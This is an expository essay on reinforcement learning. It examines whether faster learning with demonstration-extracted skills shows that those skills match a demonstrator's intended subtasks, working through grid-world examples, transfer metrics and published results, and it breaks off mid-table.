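# Downstream transfer as evidence that learned skills match intended subtasks

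## Skills, subtasks and the transfer test

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and comes to favour the actions that brought more reward. This is slow for long tasks because an agent that starts from nothing may try a great many action sequences before it earns any reward. To speed up learning, a program can cut recordings of competent behaviour into pieces, learn a short behaviour from pieces that resemble one another, and give a new agent these behaviours as ready-made moves. Mu and Su (2023), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations*, call such a short behaviour a "skill" when many tasks share it. Their example is picking up a cup and placing it somewhere, which is part of both making coffee and washing the cup.

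An agent with a good set of skills often learns a new task faster than an agent without one. Some researchers take this speed-up as evidence that the skills match the subtasks the demonstrator (the person or program that produced the recordings) had in mind. Whether they are right matters to anyone who wants to understand what an agent is doing. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of methods that learn at several timescales, lists interpretability as a possible benefit, though not one that every method delivers. For example, a person can follow a robot that chooses to "reach the stairs" more easily than one that chooses forces for its joints. A skill can speed up learning without corresponding to anything a person would recognise.

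### One demonstration and three ways to cut it

Kipf, Li and colleagues adapted a small grid world to test skill learning in *CompILE* (2018), and Jiang, Liu and colleagues built their own version in *Learning Options via Compression* (2022). In the later version, an agent moves on a 10 by 10 board where walls block some cells and six objects, drawn at random from ten types, occupy others. The environment offers five primitive, or single-step, actions: up, down, left, right and pick up. The agent must collect three or five listed objects in order within 50 steps.

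Jiang and colleagues generated 2,000 demonstrations with breadth-first search, which checks every one-step route, then every two-step route, and so on until one succeeds. In each demonstration, the agent collects three objects. The recordings contain the positions and actions but not the list or the rewards, so a program that extracts skills has to work out from the movements alone where one subtask ends and the next begins.

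Suppose the list reads key, cup, flower. The agent takes five steps to the key, three to the cup and three to the flower, and picks up each object when it reaches it. There are at least three reasonable ways to divide these 14 actions.

| Decomposition | Length of each piece | Cuts fall after step |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the object and pick it up | 6, 4, 4 | 6, 10 |
| Go to it, then pick it up | 5, 1, 3, 1, 3, 1 | 5, 6, 9, 10, 13 |
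| Equal chunks of four steps | 4, 4, 4, 2 | 4, 8, 12 |

The equal chunks ignore the objects. The second chunk, for instance, contains the last step towards the key, the pick-up, and two steps towards the cup. Yet all three decompositions reproduce the 14 recorded actions exactly. This is a general problem for the usual extraction methods, which look for the skills that make the recorded actions most probable. Jiang and colleagues point out that using one skill for each whole recording, or one for each single step, also fits perfectly but is useless.

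Methods disagree in practice as well. In a robot experiment from *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (2025), one algorithm put most of the demonstration into a single skill, while another split the end of one phase into too many skills. Kipf and colleagues specified the number of pieces and added a preference for pieces of a typical length, which kept their program from choosing single-step pieces or one piece for everything. Jiang and colleagues prefer the decomposition that gives the shortest description of all the recordings. These preferences are sensible, but they come from the researchers rather than the demonstrator.

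Cut points also don't determine what each skill is. On the pick-up tasks, Kipf and colleagues' program cut in the right places, but the codes it learned mostly represented locations, while the task list named types of object. In the example, "collect whatever lies in the upper left" and "collect the key" could both end after step 6, but they would lead to different behavior if the key were somewhere else.

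### Skills, options and subtasks

A skill, then, is a learned behaviour lasting several steps that an agent can call as one action. Its formal version is the option, which Klissarov and colleagues define as a triple (I, π, β):

- I, the start set, fixes the states in which the option may begin.
- π, the policy, gives the probability of each action in each state while the option runs.
- β, the stopping rule, gives the probability that the option ends when the agent arrives in a given state.

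For "go to the key and pick it up", the start set contains every state in which the key is still on the board. The policy follows a short route and then picks up the key. The stopping rule gives 1 once the agent holds the key and 0 before that. The stopping rule for a four-step chunk depends on a clock instead of the board. Klissarov and colleagues mention that an option could stop with a constant probability at every step, which removes the need for a clock. With a probability of 1/4, the option lasts four steps on average.

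Researchers seldom learn all three parts of an option. In *Learning Options from Demonstration using Skill Segmentation*, Cockcroft, Mawjee and colleagues (2020) learned all three from human demonstrations in a grid of four rooms. They divided the recordings into segments, inferred a reward that would explain the behaviour in each segment, and then learned where each option should start and stop. Kipf and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues keep only the policy and the stopping rule, so their skills may start anywhere. A skill library is the set of skills learned from one body of demonstrations.

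A subtask is a part of a task with its own goal, such as "fetch the key". A skill may have no such goal. For example, moving four steps in whatever direction the recording went is a valid option but not a subtask. Researchers often use "skill" and "subtask" interchangeably. *Identifying Selections for Unsupervised Subtask Discovery* (Qiu, Zheng and Zhang, 2024) uses "subtask" with much the same meaning as "option" or "skill". It defines subtasks as the smallest set of options that can generate every piece of the recordings, with the condition that pieces showing different policies in the same state must belong to different options. Turning left and turning right at a crossroads therefore count as separate subtasks.

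This definition is precise, but it makes a subtask a property of the recordings, whereas a subtask in the ordinary sense belongs to whoever has the goal. The difference matters because if a subtask is whatever option best accounts for the data, then a library that best accounts for the data has found the subtasks by definition, whatever the demonstrator intended.

### What "intended" can mean

"The intended subtasks" can mean the plan that guided the demonstrator, the account the demonstrator would give afterwards, or the division of the task that a benchmark designer or annotator wrote down.

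Strictly speaking, the intended decomposition is the plan that guides the demonstrator while acting. Psychologists have some reason to think that people's behaviour depends on this plan. *We do as we construe* presents the view that when a person construes a stretch of behaviour as one task, it also runs as one unit in the mind. Two people could then make the same 14 moves on the grid, and so leave identical recordings, while following different plans, one thinking of three errands and the other of clearing the left side of the board before the right.

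What people say about their plans is weaker evidence. We say that we are going to make scrambled eggs, and leave out finding the bowl and cracking the shells. The short phrase is convenient, and *Chunking of Control* treats it as a separate question whether the intention itself also sets up those steps. A goal-level description may therefore reflect how people talk more than how they organised the action.

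*Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2022) tested how closely people's stated subgoals match their behaviour. The analysis covered 806 participants, each of whom practised navigating a network of eight linked locations, with 30 different networks across the study. Participants were then asked which location they would visit along the way, which they would set as a subgoal, and which would be best for instant teleportation. Answers to the first two questions agreed almost perfectly across locations (a correlation of 0.98), while the teleportation answers agreed only moderately with the explicit subgoal answers (0.58). When a participant had earlier taken one of several shortest routes between the same two points, that route was consistent with the subgoal they later named in 75.3% of cases, compared with 70.5% expected from choosing at random among the shortest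 routes.

The researchers conclude that the questions are a valid way to study planning, and with this many participants the difference is statistically reliable. But the difference is only about five percentage points, and the later answer adds little to what the map already implies about the plan behind any one recording. Passing through a location also does not show that a person was aiming for it.

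Physical traces can help with timing. *The dynamic nature of cognition during wayfinding* matched people's later accounts of their thoughts to video of the journey, and used eye-tracking to independently check whether they had looked at what they said they had. Eye-tracking can confirm that a traveller glanced at a signpost, but not that the signpost marked the end of the first leg in the traveller's plan.

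Robot researchers have also used gaze to decide where to divide demonstrations into subtasks. *Enhancing Reusability of Learned Skills for Robot Manipulation via Gaze Information* (2025) relies on the fact that a person steering a robot looks at landmarks relevant to the current step, so a shift of gaze suggests a new subtask. In *Gaze-Guided Task Decomposition for Imitation Learning in Robotic Manipulation* (2025), this approach divided the wrapping of a candy into four parts, from picking up the candy to folding the towel around it. Across three tasks, only 1 of 280 demonstrations departed from the usual timing or number of parts, which is good evidence that the method is consistent. The researchers also judged that the parts "align with human intuition", but the parts may not match the operators' own plans.

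The third thing is the reference decomposition, the division researchers treat as correct. For the grid, Jiang and colleagues chose what they call a natural decomposition, with one piece for moving to and picking up each object. They score a library by boundary F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R). Precision is the share of learned cuts that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of reference cuts that the program found.

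If the reference in the 14-step example treats "go to the object and pick it up" as one subtask, a program that separates going from picking up finds both reference cuts, for a recall of 1. Only two of its five cuts are in the reference, for a precision of 0.4, so its F1 is 0.57. The equal chunks score 0. If the designer had written "go, then pick up" instead, the go-and-pick-up program would score 0.57. Scores also depend on the tolerance, which is how far a cut can be from a reference cut and still count as correct. With a tolerance of two steps, and each reference cut matching only once, the equal chunks rise from 0 to 0.8. Kipf and colleagues report results with no tolerance and with a tolerance of one step.

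The annotator can also be a model. In *MobiAgent* (2026), a language model checks a proposed list of skill segments for coherence using only the text, not the recording. In *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026), an AI agent chooses the number of skills and their boundaries, and is instructed to make neighbouring skills overlap so that the handover between them is smooth. Those instructions are reasonable for training a robot, but a demonstrator's plan has no reason to contain overlaps.

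Kipf and colleagues generated the grid demonstrations with a shortest-path algorithm, and those for a simulated arm that touches coloured targets with a hand-written controller. Neither program can explain its behaviour afterwards, and each has a plan only in a limited sense. On the grid, the list of objects justifies a subtask boundary after each pick-up, because the program's target changes there. But the shortest-path algorithm doesn't determine whether walking to an object and picking it up are one subtask or two.

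In some of Kipf and colleagues' tasks, the agent only has to visit an object, and it sometimes walks over one by accident on its way elsewhere. Kipf and colleagues acknowledge that the correct boundaries are then ambiguous, even though they wrote the rules that produced the data. A high boundary F1 in experiments of this kind shows that the learned boundaries agree with the designer's.

### The transfer test, step by step

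Researchers can run a transfer test without any reference decomposition, which is much of its appeal. On the grid it goes as follows.

1. A program extracts a skill library from the demonstrations, all of which collect three objects.
2. The researchers freeze the library. They keep the skill policies and the stopping rule, and Jiang and colleagues also drop any skill that the program hardly used when encoding the recordings.
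3. They give the library to a downstream learner, the algorithm that will learn the new tasks. Both grid studies add the skills to the primitive actions. Other designs substitute skills for primitive actions, and this can do harm: as Klissarov and colleagues note, primitive actions alone can always express the best policy, whereas a fixed set of options may exclude it.
4. The downstream learner trains on downstream tasks, meaning new ones that played no part in the extraction. These have fresh boards and lists of three or five objects, with a reward either after each correct pick-up or only once the whole list is complete. When the learner calls a skill, the skill runs until its stopping rule ends it, and the learner then chooses again.
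5. The researchers compare the result with a learner that has only the primitive actions.

Both grid studies also compare against a learner that first trains to copy the same demonstrations but receives no skills. Without this comparison, it would be unclear whether a gain came from the way the program cut the recordings or only from having seen competent behaviour.

The transfer test differs in other applications. Qiu and colleagues test whether their learned skills help an agent imitate new tasks in a simulated kitchen. Zhu, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories*, also use a simulated kitchen and report solving an unseen task by running their skills in sequence. *Open-World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations* (2025) splits Minecraft videos into skills, then measures success on long tasks, such as making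 an iron pickaxe from an empty inventory.

Transfer is the gain in learning speed or final performance that the library brings. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, set out the standard ways to measure it. Time to threshold counts the samples, usually steps in the environment, that a learner needs to reach a fixed level of reward. Jumpstart compares reward at the very beginning of the new task, before any learning on it. Asymptotic performance compares the final reward once learning has levelled off. Total reward adds up everything a learner earns in training, which is the area under its learning curve, and the transfer ratio compares two such areas:

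r = (area with transfer − area without transfer) / area without transfer

Each measure has a weakness. A threshold is partly arbitrary, and the apparent benefit of transfer depends on where the researchers set it. Jumpstart ignores learning in the target task. Final reward can be hard to measure because it can be hard to tell when a learner has levelled off, and two learners may reach the same final reward after very different amounts of practice. The transfer ratio depends on how the task gives reward. Taylor and Stone give an example in which the area under the learning curve is 1,000 with transfer and 500 without, for a ratio of 1. If both learners trained for 500 episodes and received one extra point at the end of each, the areas would become 1,500 and 1,000 and the ratio would fall to 0.5, though neither learner behaved differently.

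Taylor and Stone distinguish total learning time, which includes the earlier learning, from time on the new task alone. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) makes the same distinction under the names strong and weak transfer. The grid studies plot learning on the new task only, so they don't count the demonstrations or the skill extraction. Klissarov and colleagues warn that finding the structure of a problem can take more samples and computation than solving the problem directly. This matters a lot for deciding whether skills are worth learning, but less for judging whether they match the intended subtasks, because all these measures compare the rewards of two learners and none uses the demonstrator's plan.

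### From "the skills transfer" to "the skills match"

Written out, the inference from transfer to intended subtasks looks like this:

- Premise: a program extracted a skill library from demonstrations.
- Premise: a learner with the library learned new tasks faster, or reached a higher reward, than a learner without it.
- Conclusion: the skills match the subtasks that the demonstrator intended.

The conclusion does not follow from the two premises. The argument also needs the premise that only skills matching the intended subtasks would transfer, which writers usually leave unstated. Researchers more often have grounds to believe the converse, that skills matching the intended subtasks would transfer. The converse is not enough, because it allows many other kinds of skill to transfer just as well.

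Published work comes close to inferring from transfer alone that learned skills match the intended subtasks, but does not fully rely on that inference. In *Syntactic Inductive Biases for Deep Learning Methods* (2022), an agent learned options on two-part tasks and then reused them on a longer three-part task. The paper treats this reuse as confirmation that options can model subtasks. It also compared the options with the known subtasks directly and found perfect agreement in four of five runs, so its claim has more support than reuse alone would give. Qiu and colleagues argue that a structure in conflict with the true process behind the data "may" worsen later performance. This is a cautious form of the inference's unstated premise. Inferring a match from successful transfer requires that a mismatch will worsen performance, and by enough to notice.

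Jiang and colleagues are more careful, asking separately whether their skills are meaningful and whether they speed up learning. This was useful because a rival library whose skills ended at seemingly random points did about as well as theirs on the three-object tasks.

A defender of the inference can adopt a weaker premise, that skill libraries matching the intended subtasks transfer more often or more strongly than others. Transfer is then some evidence of a match, and how strong that evidence is depends on the probabilities involved. "Match" still needs a definition. On the grid, skills can be checked only against the designer's decomposition, and with human demonstrators the reference is often an annotator's. Agreement with either reference does not by itself establish agreement with the demonstrator's plan. Whether even the weaker premise is plausible depends on which properties of a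 skill speed up learning.

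## Why being given skills speeds up learning

A skill library can speed up learning in at least four ways: the agent makes fewer decisions in each attempt at the task, its exploration holds a direction for several steps, its behavior stays close to what the demonstrators did, and information about a reward reaches earlier decisions sooner. If skills the demonstrators never intended would provide one of these benefits equally well, a speed-up from that benefit is weak evidence that the learned skills match the intended subtasks.

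### Fewer decisions per episode

Suppose the agent in the earlier grid example needs five moves to reach the first listed object, seven to reach the second and nine to reach the third. With the three pick-ups, the task takes 24 steps, and the reward comes only when the list is complete. For a rough idea of the search, assume that the agent chooses at random and that exactly one sequence of choices succeeds, though neither assumption holds exactly.

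With five primitive actions, there are 5^24 possible 24-step sequences, or about 6 × 10^16. If the agent also has ten "fetch" skills, one for each type of object, it has 15 actions to choose from but needs only three choices, so there are 15^3 = 3,375 sequences. With ten unintended skills that each last four steps, it would need six choices, so there would be 15^6 sequences, or about 11 million. The table also shows a five-object list that takes 40 steps.

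| Actions available | Choices, three objects | Sequences | Choices, five objects | Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 primitive actions | 24 | 6 × 10^16 | 40 | 9 × 10^27 |
| 5 primitives and 10 four-step skills | 6 | 11 million | 10 | 6 × 10^11 |
| 5 primitives and 10 fetch skills | 3 | 3,375 | 5 | 760,000 |

The agent picks up the three objects at steps 6, 14 and 24, while the four-step skills end at steps 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. Before step 24, no skill ends at the same step as an errand. These unintended skills still shrink the search by a factor of about 5 billion, and the fetch skills shrink it by a further factor of 3,375.

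A transfer test that compares either library with primitive actions alone would therefore show a very large gain. Whether it would also show a difference between the libraries depends on how long the learner trains. At 24 steps per attempt, random search needs an average of about 81,000 steps to succeed with the fetch skills and about 270 million with the four-step skills. With 10 million steps, a learner would almost certainly succeed with the fetch skills but would have less than a 4% chance with the four-step skills. With a billion, it would very probably succeed with both.

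Assuming a single correct sequence understates the chance of success with primitive actions, because the agent can order its moves in many ways. On an open board there could be about 44,000 shortest routes through these three objects, though even then only about one random attempt in 10^12 would succeed. The calculation also favors the four-step skills. There are 625 possible sequences of four primitive actions, so ten fixed sequences could not supply the right one at every point. The figure of 11 million holds only if the skills respond to the board or the tasks repeatedly require the same few movements.

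Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024), in *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, formalize this kind of reasoning for deterministic environments where the only reward is for reaching a goal. They define two measures of difficulty. Exploration difficulty is the average of −log q, where q is the probability that an agent acting at random reaches the goal from a given starting state. Learning difficulty is the number of available actions multiplied by the average length of the shortest solution, and estimates how much experience the agent must process after it finds the reward.

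On the grid, learning difficulty is 5 × 24 = 120 with primitive actions, 15 × 6 = 90 with the four-step skills and 15 × 3 = 45 with the fetch skills. These gains are far smaller than the gains in search. Two-step skills would cut the search to about 10^14 sequences but raise learning difficulty to 15 × 12 = 180. They would help the agent find the reward, then slow its learning from that experience. Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama prove that skills have both effects in some environments, and conclude that skills are better suited to helping exploration than to helping an agent learn from experience it already has.

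The researchers tested the measures on four small environments, including a two-object version of Kipf and colleagues' grid. For each environment, they built 31 sets of macro-actions, fixed sequences of actions that ignore the state, and compared them with the primitive actions alone. A weighted combination of the two measures correlated with the number of steps four learning algorithms needed, mostly at around 0.7 or above, though one correlation on a sliding-tile puzzle was only 0.40. The researchers chose the weights that gave the highest correlation, so these results are somewhat inflated.

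Skills do well on these measures if they make solutions short and if one solution works from many starting states. Neither measure refers to a demonstrator. There is good reason to expect intended subtasks to transfer, because "fetch the key, fetch the cup, fetch the flower" works on every board with that list, wherever the objects lie, while a string of four-step movements works on few. But the measures favour shorter solutions without limit. Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama point out that a single skill able to solve every state would reduce learning difficulty to the number of primitive actions plus one, which is 6 on the grid. That skill would be the best possible for transfer, but it would not divide the task into subtasks.

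### Faster spread of reward information

Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step they revise it:

Q(s_t, a_t) ← r_t + γ Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose the only reward comes at step 24. The first round of revisions changes the estimate for step 24, the second changes the estimate for step 23, and the estimate for step 1 doesn't change until the 24th round. An agent that treats a four-step skill as one action needs six rounds to change that estimate, and an agent with the fetch skills needs three.

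This benefit depends on how long a skill lasts. A four-step skill that ends halfway between the key and the cup propagates reward back as far as any other four-step skill. An intended subtask has an advantage here only if it lasts longer.

An agent can also get most of this benefit without any skills, by adding up the rewards over n steps before it consults its estimate:

Q(s_t, a_t) ← r_t + γ r_{t+1} + … + γ^(n−1) r_{t+n−1} + γ^n Q(s_{t+n}, a_{t+n})

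The drawback is bias, because stored rewards reflect the behaviour of whoever collected the data, which may differ from what the agent would do now (*Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (Li, Zhou and Levine, 2025) removes the bias by estimating the value of a whole chunk of actions, so that the summed rewards come from exactly those actions. The chunks have a fixed length and no intended meaning.

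### Exploration that holds a direction

An agent that picks a new random direction at every step tends to stay near where it started. On an open board, its root-mean-square distance from the start after 24 steps is √24, or about 5 cells. If it keeps each direction for four steps, it gets almost 10 cells away over the same 24 steps. This gain, too, doesn't require the agent to be heading for a particular goal.

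Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, compared hierarchical and ordinary agents on four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot walks to a target or pushes a block to it. In a hierarchical agent, a high-level policy chooses a goal or an option every few steps (ten by default), and a low-level policy turns that choice into joint movements. The hierarchical agents did well, while the ordinary agents made almost no progress. The hierarchical agents learned both levels online through trial and error, not from demonstrations. The experiment is evidence about why skills help, but it can't show whether skills extracted from demonstrations match the intended subtasks.

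Nachum and colleagues sorted the claimed benefits into four hypotheses.

| | High-level actions last several steps | High-level actions are meaningful |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Rewards reach earlier decisions faster | It is easier to learn the value of "go north" than of a joint force |
| Exploration | Random choices hold a direction | Random choices are among sensible moves |

The experiments gave training and exploration separate horizons. The training horizon is the number of steps over which the high-level policy adds up rewards when it learns. The exploration horizon is the number of steps for which it keeps to one choice when it acts. A training horizon longer than one step was crucial on two tasks, but extending it further brought no consistent gain. Longer exploration horizons correlated with better performance on three of the four tasks. Even with an exploration horizon of one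 step, the hierarchical agents often made some progress where ordinary agents had made almost none, so these horizons did not explain the whole gap.

The researchers then trained a "shadow" agent, which had no hierarchy but got about 30% of its training data from a hierarchical agent and the rest from its own attempts. It performed about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth, provided that it added up rewards over three steps. If high-level actions made learning itself easier, the shadow agent should have lagged behind. An ordinary agent that added up rewards in the same way but had no shared experience still made almost no progress.

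Simpler methods could also improve exploration. Switching Ensemble trains five ordinary agents to maximise the same reward and, every few steps, gives control to one of them at random. Explore & Exploit switches control between an agent that seeks reward and an agent that practises reaching random positions. Each method matched the hierarchical agents on three of the four tasks. Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy on these tasks came from better exploration.

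Switching Ensemble is the most relevant result here because it has no subgoals and no high-level policy, so its success can't come from a good division of the task. The success of Explore & Exploit suggests that exploring in meaningful terms helps. But a move such as "go two metres north" can be meaningful without being an intended subtask, and the researchers themselves chose to express the goals as positions. Nachum and colleagues also note that they did not test transfer between tasks, where hierarchy might bring other benefits.

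A later result suggests that learning from experience plays a larger role. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), researchers trained sequence models, froze them, and then trained a controller to steer a frozen model by changing its internal activations. Agents built this way had the highest success rate at the start of training, which fits the exploration account. The comparison agents also had some early success but failed to build on it, and the paper concludes that temporal abstraction helps an agent exploit its experience as well as explore. Exploration could still explain part of the difference, since an agent that succeeds more often has more successes to learn from. A shadow agent would help settle this.

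### Staying near demonstrated behaviour

Recordings also show which actions are worth trying. A program can use them to learn a behaviour prior, a distribution over the actions demonstrators take in a given state, and then steer a new agent's exploration towards the likely ones. Someone holding a kettle by its handle is more likely to lift it than to sweep the table with it, and an agent that starts with this knowledge wastes fewer attempts.

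In SPiRL, the method from *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors* (Pertsch, Lee and Lim, 2020), each skill is a sequence of H actions, where H is fixed in advance. SPiRL samples H-step windows at random from recorded demonstrations and learns to compress each one into a short code, z, from which a decoder can rebuild the actions. Because the windows can start anywhere, a skill may begin in the middle of one subtask and end in the middle of the next. SPiRL also learns a prior, p(z | s), over the skills that demonstrators used in state s.

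They tested the method in three simulated environments.

| Environment | Demonstrator | Recordings | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | A program that planned routes with a map | 85,000 routes through small random mazes | Reach a distant goal in a maze four times as large |
| Block stacking | A scripted program with added noise | 37,000 sequences with five blocks | Stack as many of eleven blocks as possible |
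| Kitchen | People operating a robot arm remotely | 400 sequences, each with four manipulations | Perform four manipulations in a new combination |

On the new task, a high-level policy π chooses a skill, the agent carries it out for H steps, and the policy chooses again. The policy learns to maximise

J = E[ Σ_t ( r̃(s_t, z_t) − α D_KL( π(z_t | s_t) ‖ p(z_t | s_t) ) ) ]

The term r̃ is the reward collected over the H steps of a skill. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's choices depart from the prior, and α sets how heavily that departure is penalized. In a state where demonstrators never tried to open the microwave, the policy learns to try it only if the expected reward outweighs the penalty.

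Pertsch and colleagues then removed one part at a time. An agent with the same skills but no prior never reached the goal in the maze, and only rarely stacked blocks or moved kitchen objects. On the robot tasks it did no better than an agent that learned from scratch, and sometimes worse. An agent with a prior over single actions but no skills did about as well as one that copied the recordings, and failed on the longer tasks. In one set of example runs in the kitchen, the agent with both skills and a prior completed all four manipulations, the agent with only the single-action prior completed two, and the agent with only skills completed one.

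The skills were the same with and without the prior. Skills and prior were trained together, but the prior's training signal was blocked from changing the skill codes. Both agents' libraries therefore matched the demonstrator's subtasks to the same degree, yet only the agent with the prior transferred well. A researcher who tested the skills only without the prior would have concluded that they were useless. Each method had only three runs, but the gaps are large.

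In the grid example, a good prior can more than make up for a worse decomposition. Suppose a prior narrows the options to three at each decision and always includes the right one. A learner with the unintended four-step skills then has to search 3^6 = 729 sequences, fewer than the 3,375 for fetch skills without a prior. Fetch skills with an equally sharp prior would need only 27, so the better decomposition still wins when the learners are the same. With primitive actions, a prior that narrowed five options to two would leave about 17 million sequences, close to the 11 million for four-step skills without a prior.

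Skills can transfer even when they are learned partly from aimless behaviour. When Pertsch and colleagues replaced half of the block-stacking recordings with random actions, their agent stacked an average of 2.0 blocks, down from 3.5 with clean recordings. The best alternative method averaged 1.5 even with clean recordings. With 75% random actions, their agent's average fell to 1.0. The useful skills presumably came from the remaining clean recordings.

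A behaviour prior does not have to contain subtasks. In *Leveraging Demonstrations with Latent Space Priors*, Gehring, Gopinath and colleagues (2022) trained one on 20 minutes of motion-capture recordings of people walking, turning, running and jumping. The prior predicts what comes next in a movement, as a language model predicts the next word, without dividing the recordings into subtasks. A simulated humanoid then had to learn tasks such as crossing gaps between platforms and catching floating spheres with a net.

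The researchers tested three uses of the prior separately: supplying some of the exploratory movements, pulling the policy towards movements like those in the recordings, and extending a single choice by the policy into several steps of movement. The comparison agent used the same low-level motor skills, so any gain came from the prior. All three uses could help, but the best one depended on the task. Extending each choice was good for exploration, while the other two did better when the humanoid had to react quickly. Boundary F1 doesn't apply to the first two uses, because they have no boundaries to score.

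### Testing the benefits in combination

Li, Zhou and Levine's 2025 experiments help show how these benefits interact. Their method, Q-chunking, chooses five actions at a time and carries them out without rechecking the state. It also keeps its choices close to sequences in previously recorded data. The researchers compared it with methods without some of these features on 25 simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves blocks or operates objects. The table gives the average success rate after a million steps of practice. The first three rows show variants of one method, and the last two show variants of another.

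| Adds up rewards over several steps | Acts in five-step chunks | Stays near recorded behaviour | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 63% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 50% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 86% |
| No | No | No | 67% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 61% |

Spreading reward information faster did not help on its own, although bias in the n-step sum may have hidden some of the benefit. Chunks did not help without something to keep the agent close to recorded behaviour. Together, the three features raised success from 63% to 86%. This is not a transfer test in the usual sense, because the agent has no frozen skill library and keeps adjusting its behaviour as it practises. But Li, Zhou and Levine chose five-step chunks because they performed well and needed little compute, so the result shows that chunks can bring a large gain without any attempt to find subtasks.

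Early in training, the Q-chunking agent's arm paused less and reached a wider range of positions than it did with the version that chose one action at a time. This fits the idea that chunks help by keeping the arm moving in a consistent direction.

Chunk length made a large difference. On a difficult three-block task, performance improved as chunks grew to ten steps. With 25-step chunks, the agent learned faster at first but succeeded less often in the end, and with 50-step chunks it never succeeded. Pertsch and colleagues saw a similar pattern in block stacking, where very short skills helped too little and very long ones slowed learning, because a longer window can contain many more behaviours. In *Spectral Alignment in Forward-Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction* (2026), an agent learned to predict which states it would reach in a grid of four rooms. Looking three steps ahead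 at a time helped a lot, but looking 50 steps ahead began to hurt because it blurred details the agent needed to navigate.

The best skill length need not match the length of the demonstrator's subtasks. Longer skills mean the agent makes fewer decisions, but they also leave it less able to react and give the program more behaviours to learn. This trade-off could make an intermediate length best even if the recordings contained no subtasks. The best length also depends on how transfer is measured, since 25-step chunks beat ten-step chunks on early learning but do worse on final performance.

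### One score for skills, learner and tasks

These experiments measure how well a particular learner performs on particular tasks when given particular skills. The transfer score can therefore change even if the match between the skills and the demonstrator's subtasks stays the same.

An agent's score on a new task depends on how it learns as well as on the skills it is given. Pertsch and colleagues' agent did well or badly with the same skills depending on whether it had a prior. *Skill-Critic* (Hao, Weaver and colleagues, 2023) extracted skills from recordings in much the same way, but let the agent keep improving them during the new task, because frozen skills can be too poor when the recordings cover too little or come from a simpler environment. Its agent performed better on navigation and robot tasks and learned a car-racing task with sparse rewards. Such an agent's score partly reflects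 skills it learned after extraction, so a good result is weaker evidence about the original library.

In Li, Zhou and Levine's comparison, an existing method with frozen pretrained skills reached 52% success, while a method without skills that also trained on the recorded data reached 67%. The two methods differ in other ways, so the lower score doesn't show that the skills were bad. Poor transfer results should be interpreted as carefully as good ones.

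The speedup from skills also depends on the task. In the grid example, suppose the agent receives a reward after each correct pick-up, instead of one reward at the end, and masters each part before it searches for the next. With primitive actions it must search 5^6 + 5^8 + 5^10 sequences, or about 10 million instead of 6 × 10^16. With fetch skills it must search 15 + 15 + 15 = 45. The advantage of the fetch skills falls from a factor of about 2 × 10^13 to about 200,000, although the skills and the demonstrator's plan are the same.

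Longer lists, by contrast, increase the advantage of fetch skills over four-step skills, from a factor of 3,375 with three objects to about 760,000 with five. More generally, Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama found that macro-actions, and options learned by Jiang and colleagues' method, gave smaller gains in environments whose solutions had fewer repeated patterns for skills to capture.

Klissarov and colleagues likewise say that a hierarchy's value depends on how well it fits the problem, and warn that a poor fit can slow learning. A demonstrator's subtasks may fit the new tasks well, particularly if those tasks resemble the ones the demonstrator was solving. In that case the intended skills should transfer, and the weaker premise from the previous section is reasonable. But skills speed up learning because they fit the new tasks, and skills the demonstrator never intended can fit them too.

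## Unintended skills that transfer well

Testing whether skills can transfer well without matching the intended subtasks requires measuring both transfer and match on the same skill library. Jiang and colleagues did this on the grid described earlier. Their method, LOVE, selects the skills that give the shortest description of the recordings. They compared it with Discovery of Deep Options (DDO) and Variational Temporal Abstraction (VTA), which optimize only for skills that make the recorded actions probable. All three learned from the same 2,000 three-object recordings.

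Without a minimum skill length, DDO and VTA learned skills that lasted a single step. Jiang and colleagues therefore added a version of each that had to learn skills of at least three steps, and LOVE had the same minimum during training. They ran each method from three random starting points and kept the run that did best on that method's own objective, so neither the reference cuts nor the transfer results influenced the choice. They used their own implementation of DDO with VTA's training procedure, so it may behave differently from the original.

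### Agreement with the reference cuts

The reference decomposition again has one piece per errand.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Boundary F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDO | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| DDO, minimum length | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| VTA | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| VTA, minimum length | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| LOVE | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

With single-step skills there is a cut after every action, so recall is perfect and precision equals the share of actions that end an errand. That precision is 0.19, so errands seem to last about five steps on average. Cuts placed at random would also have a precision of about 0.19, so the 0.26 for DDO with a minimum length is only a little better than chance. That version makes about two cuts for every errand, and roughly three in four of those cuts are in the wrong place.

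### Transfer in the four settings

Jiang and colleagues then ran the transfer test described earlier with both list lengths and both kinds of reward, and averaged each result over five runs.

| Objects | Reward | LOVE (F1 0.92) | DDO, minimum length (F1 0.35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | After each pick-up | Learns quickly | Does about as well |
| 3 | At the end only | Learns quickly | Does about as well |
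| 5 | After each pick-up | Reaches the full score | Reaches the full score after more than 8 times as many steps |
| 5 | At the end only | Reaches a high score | Scores 0 |

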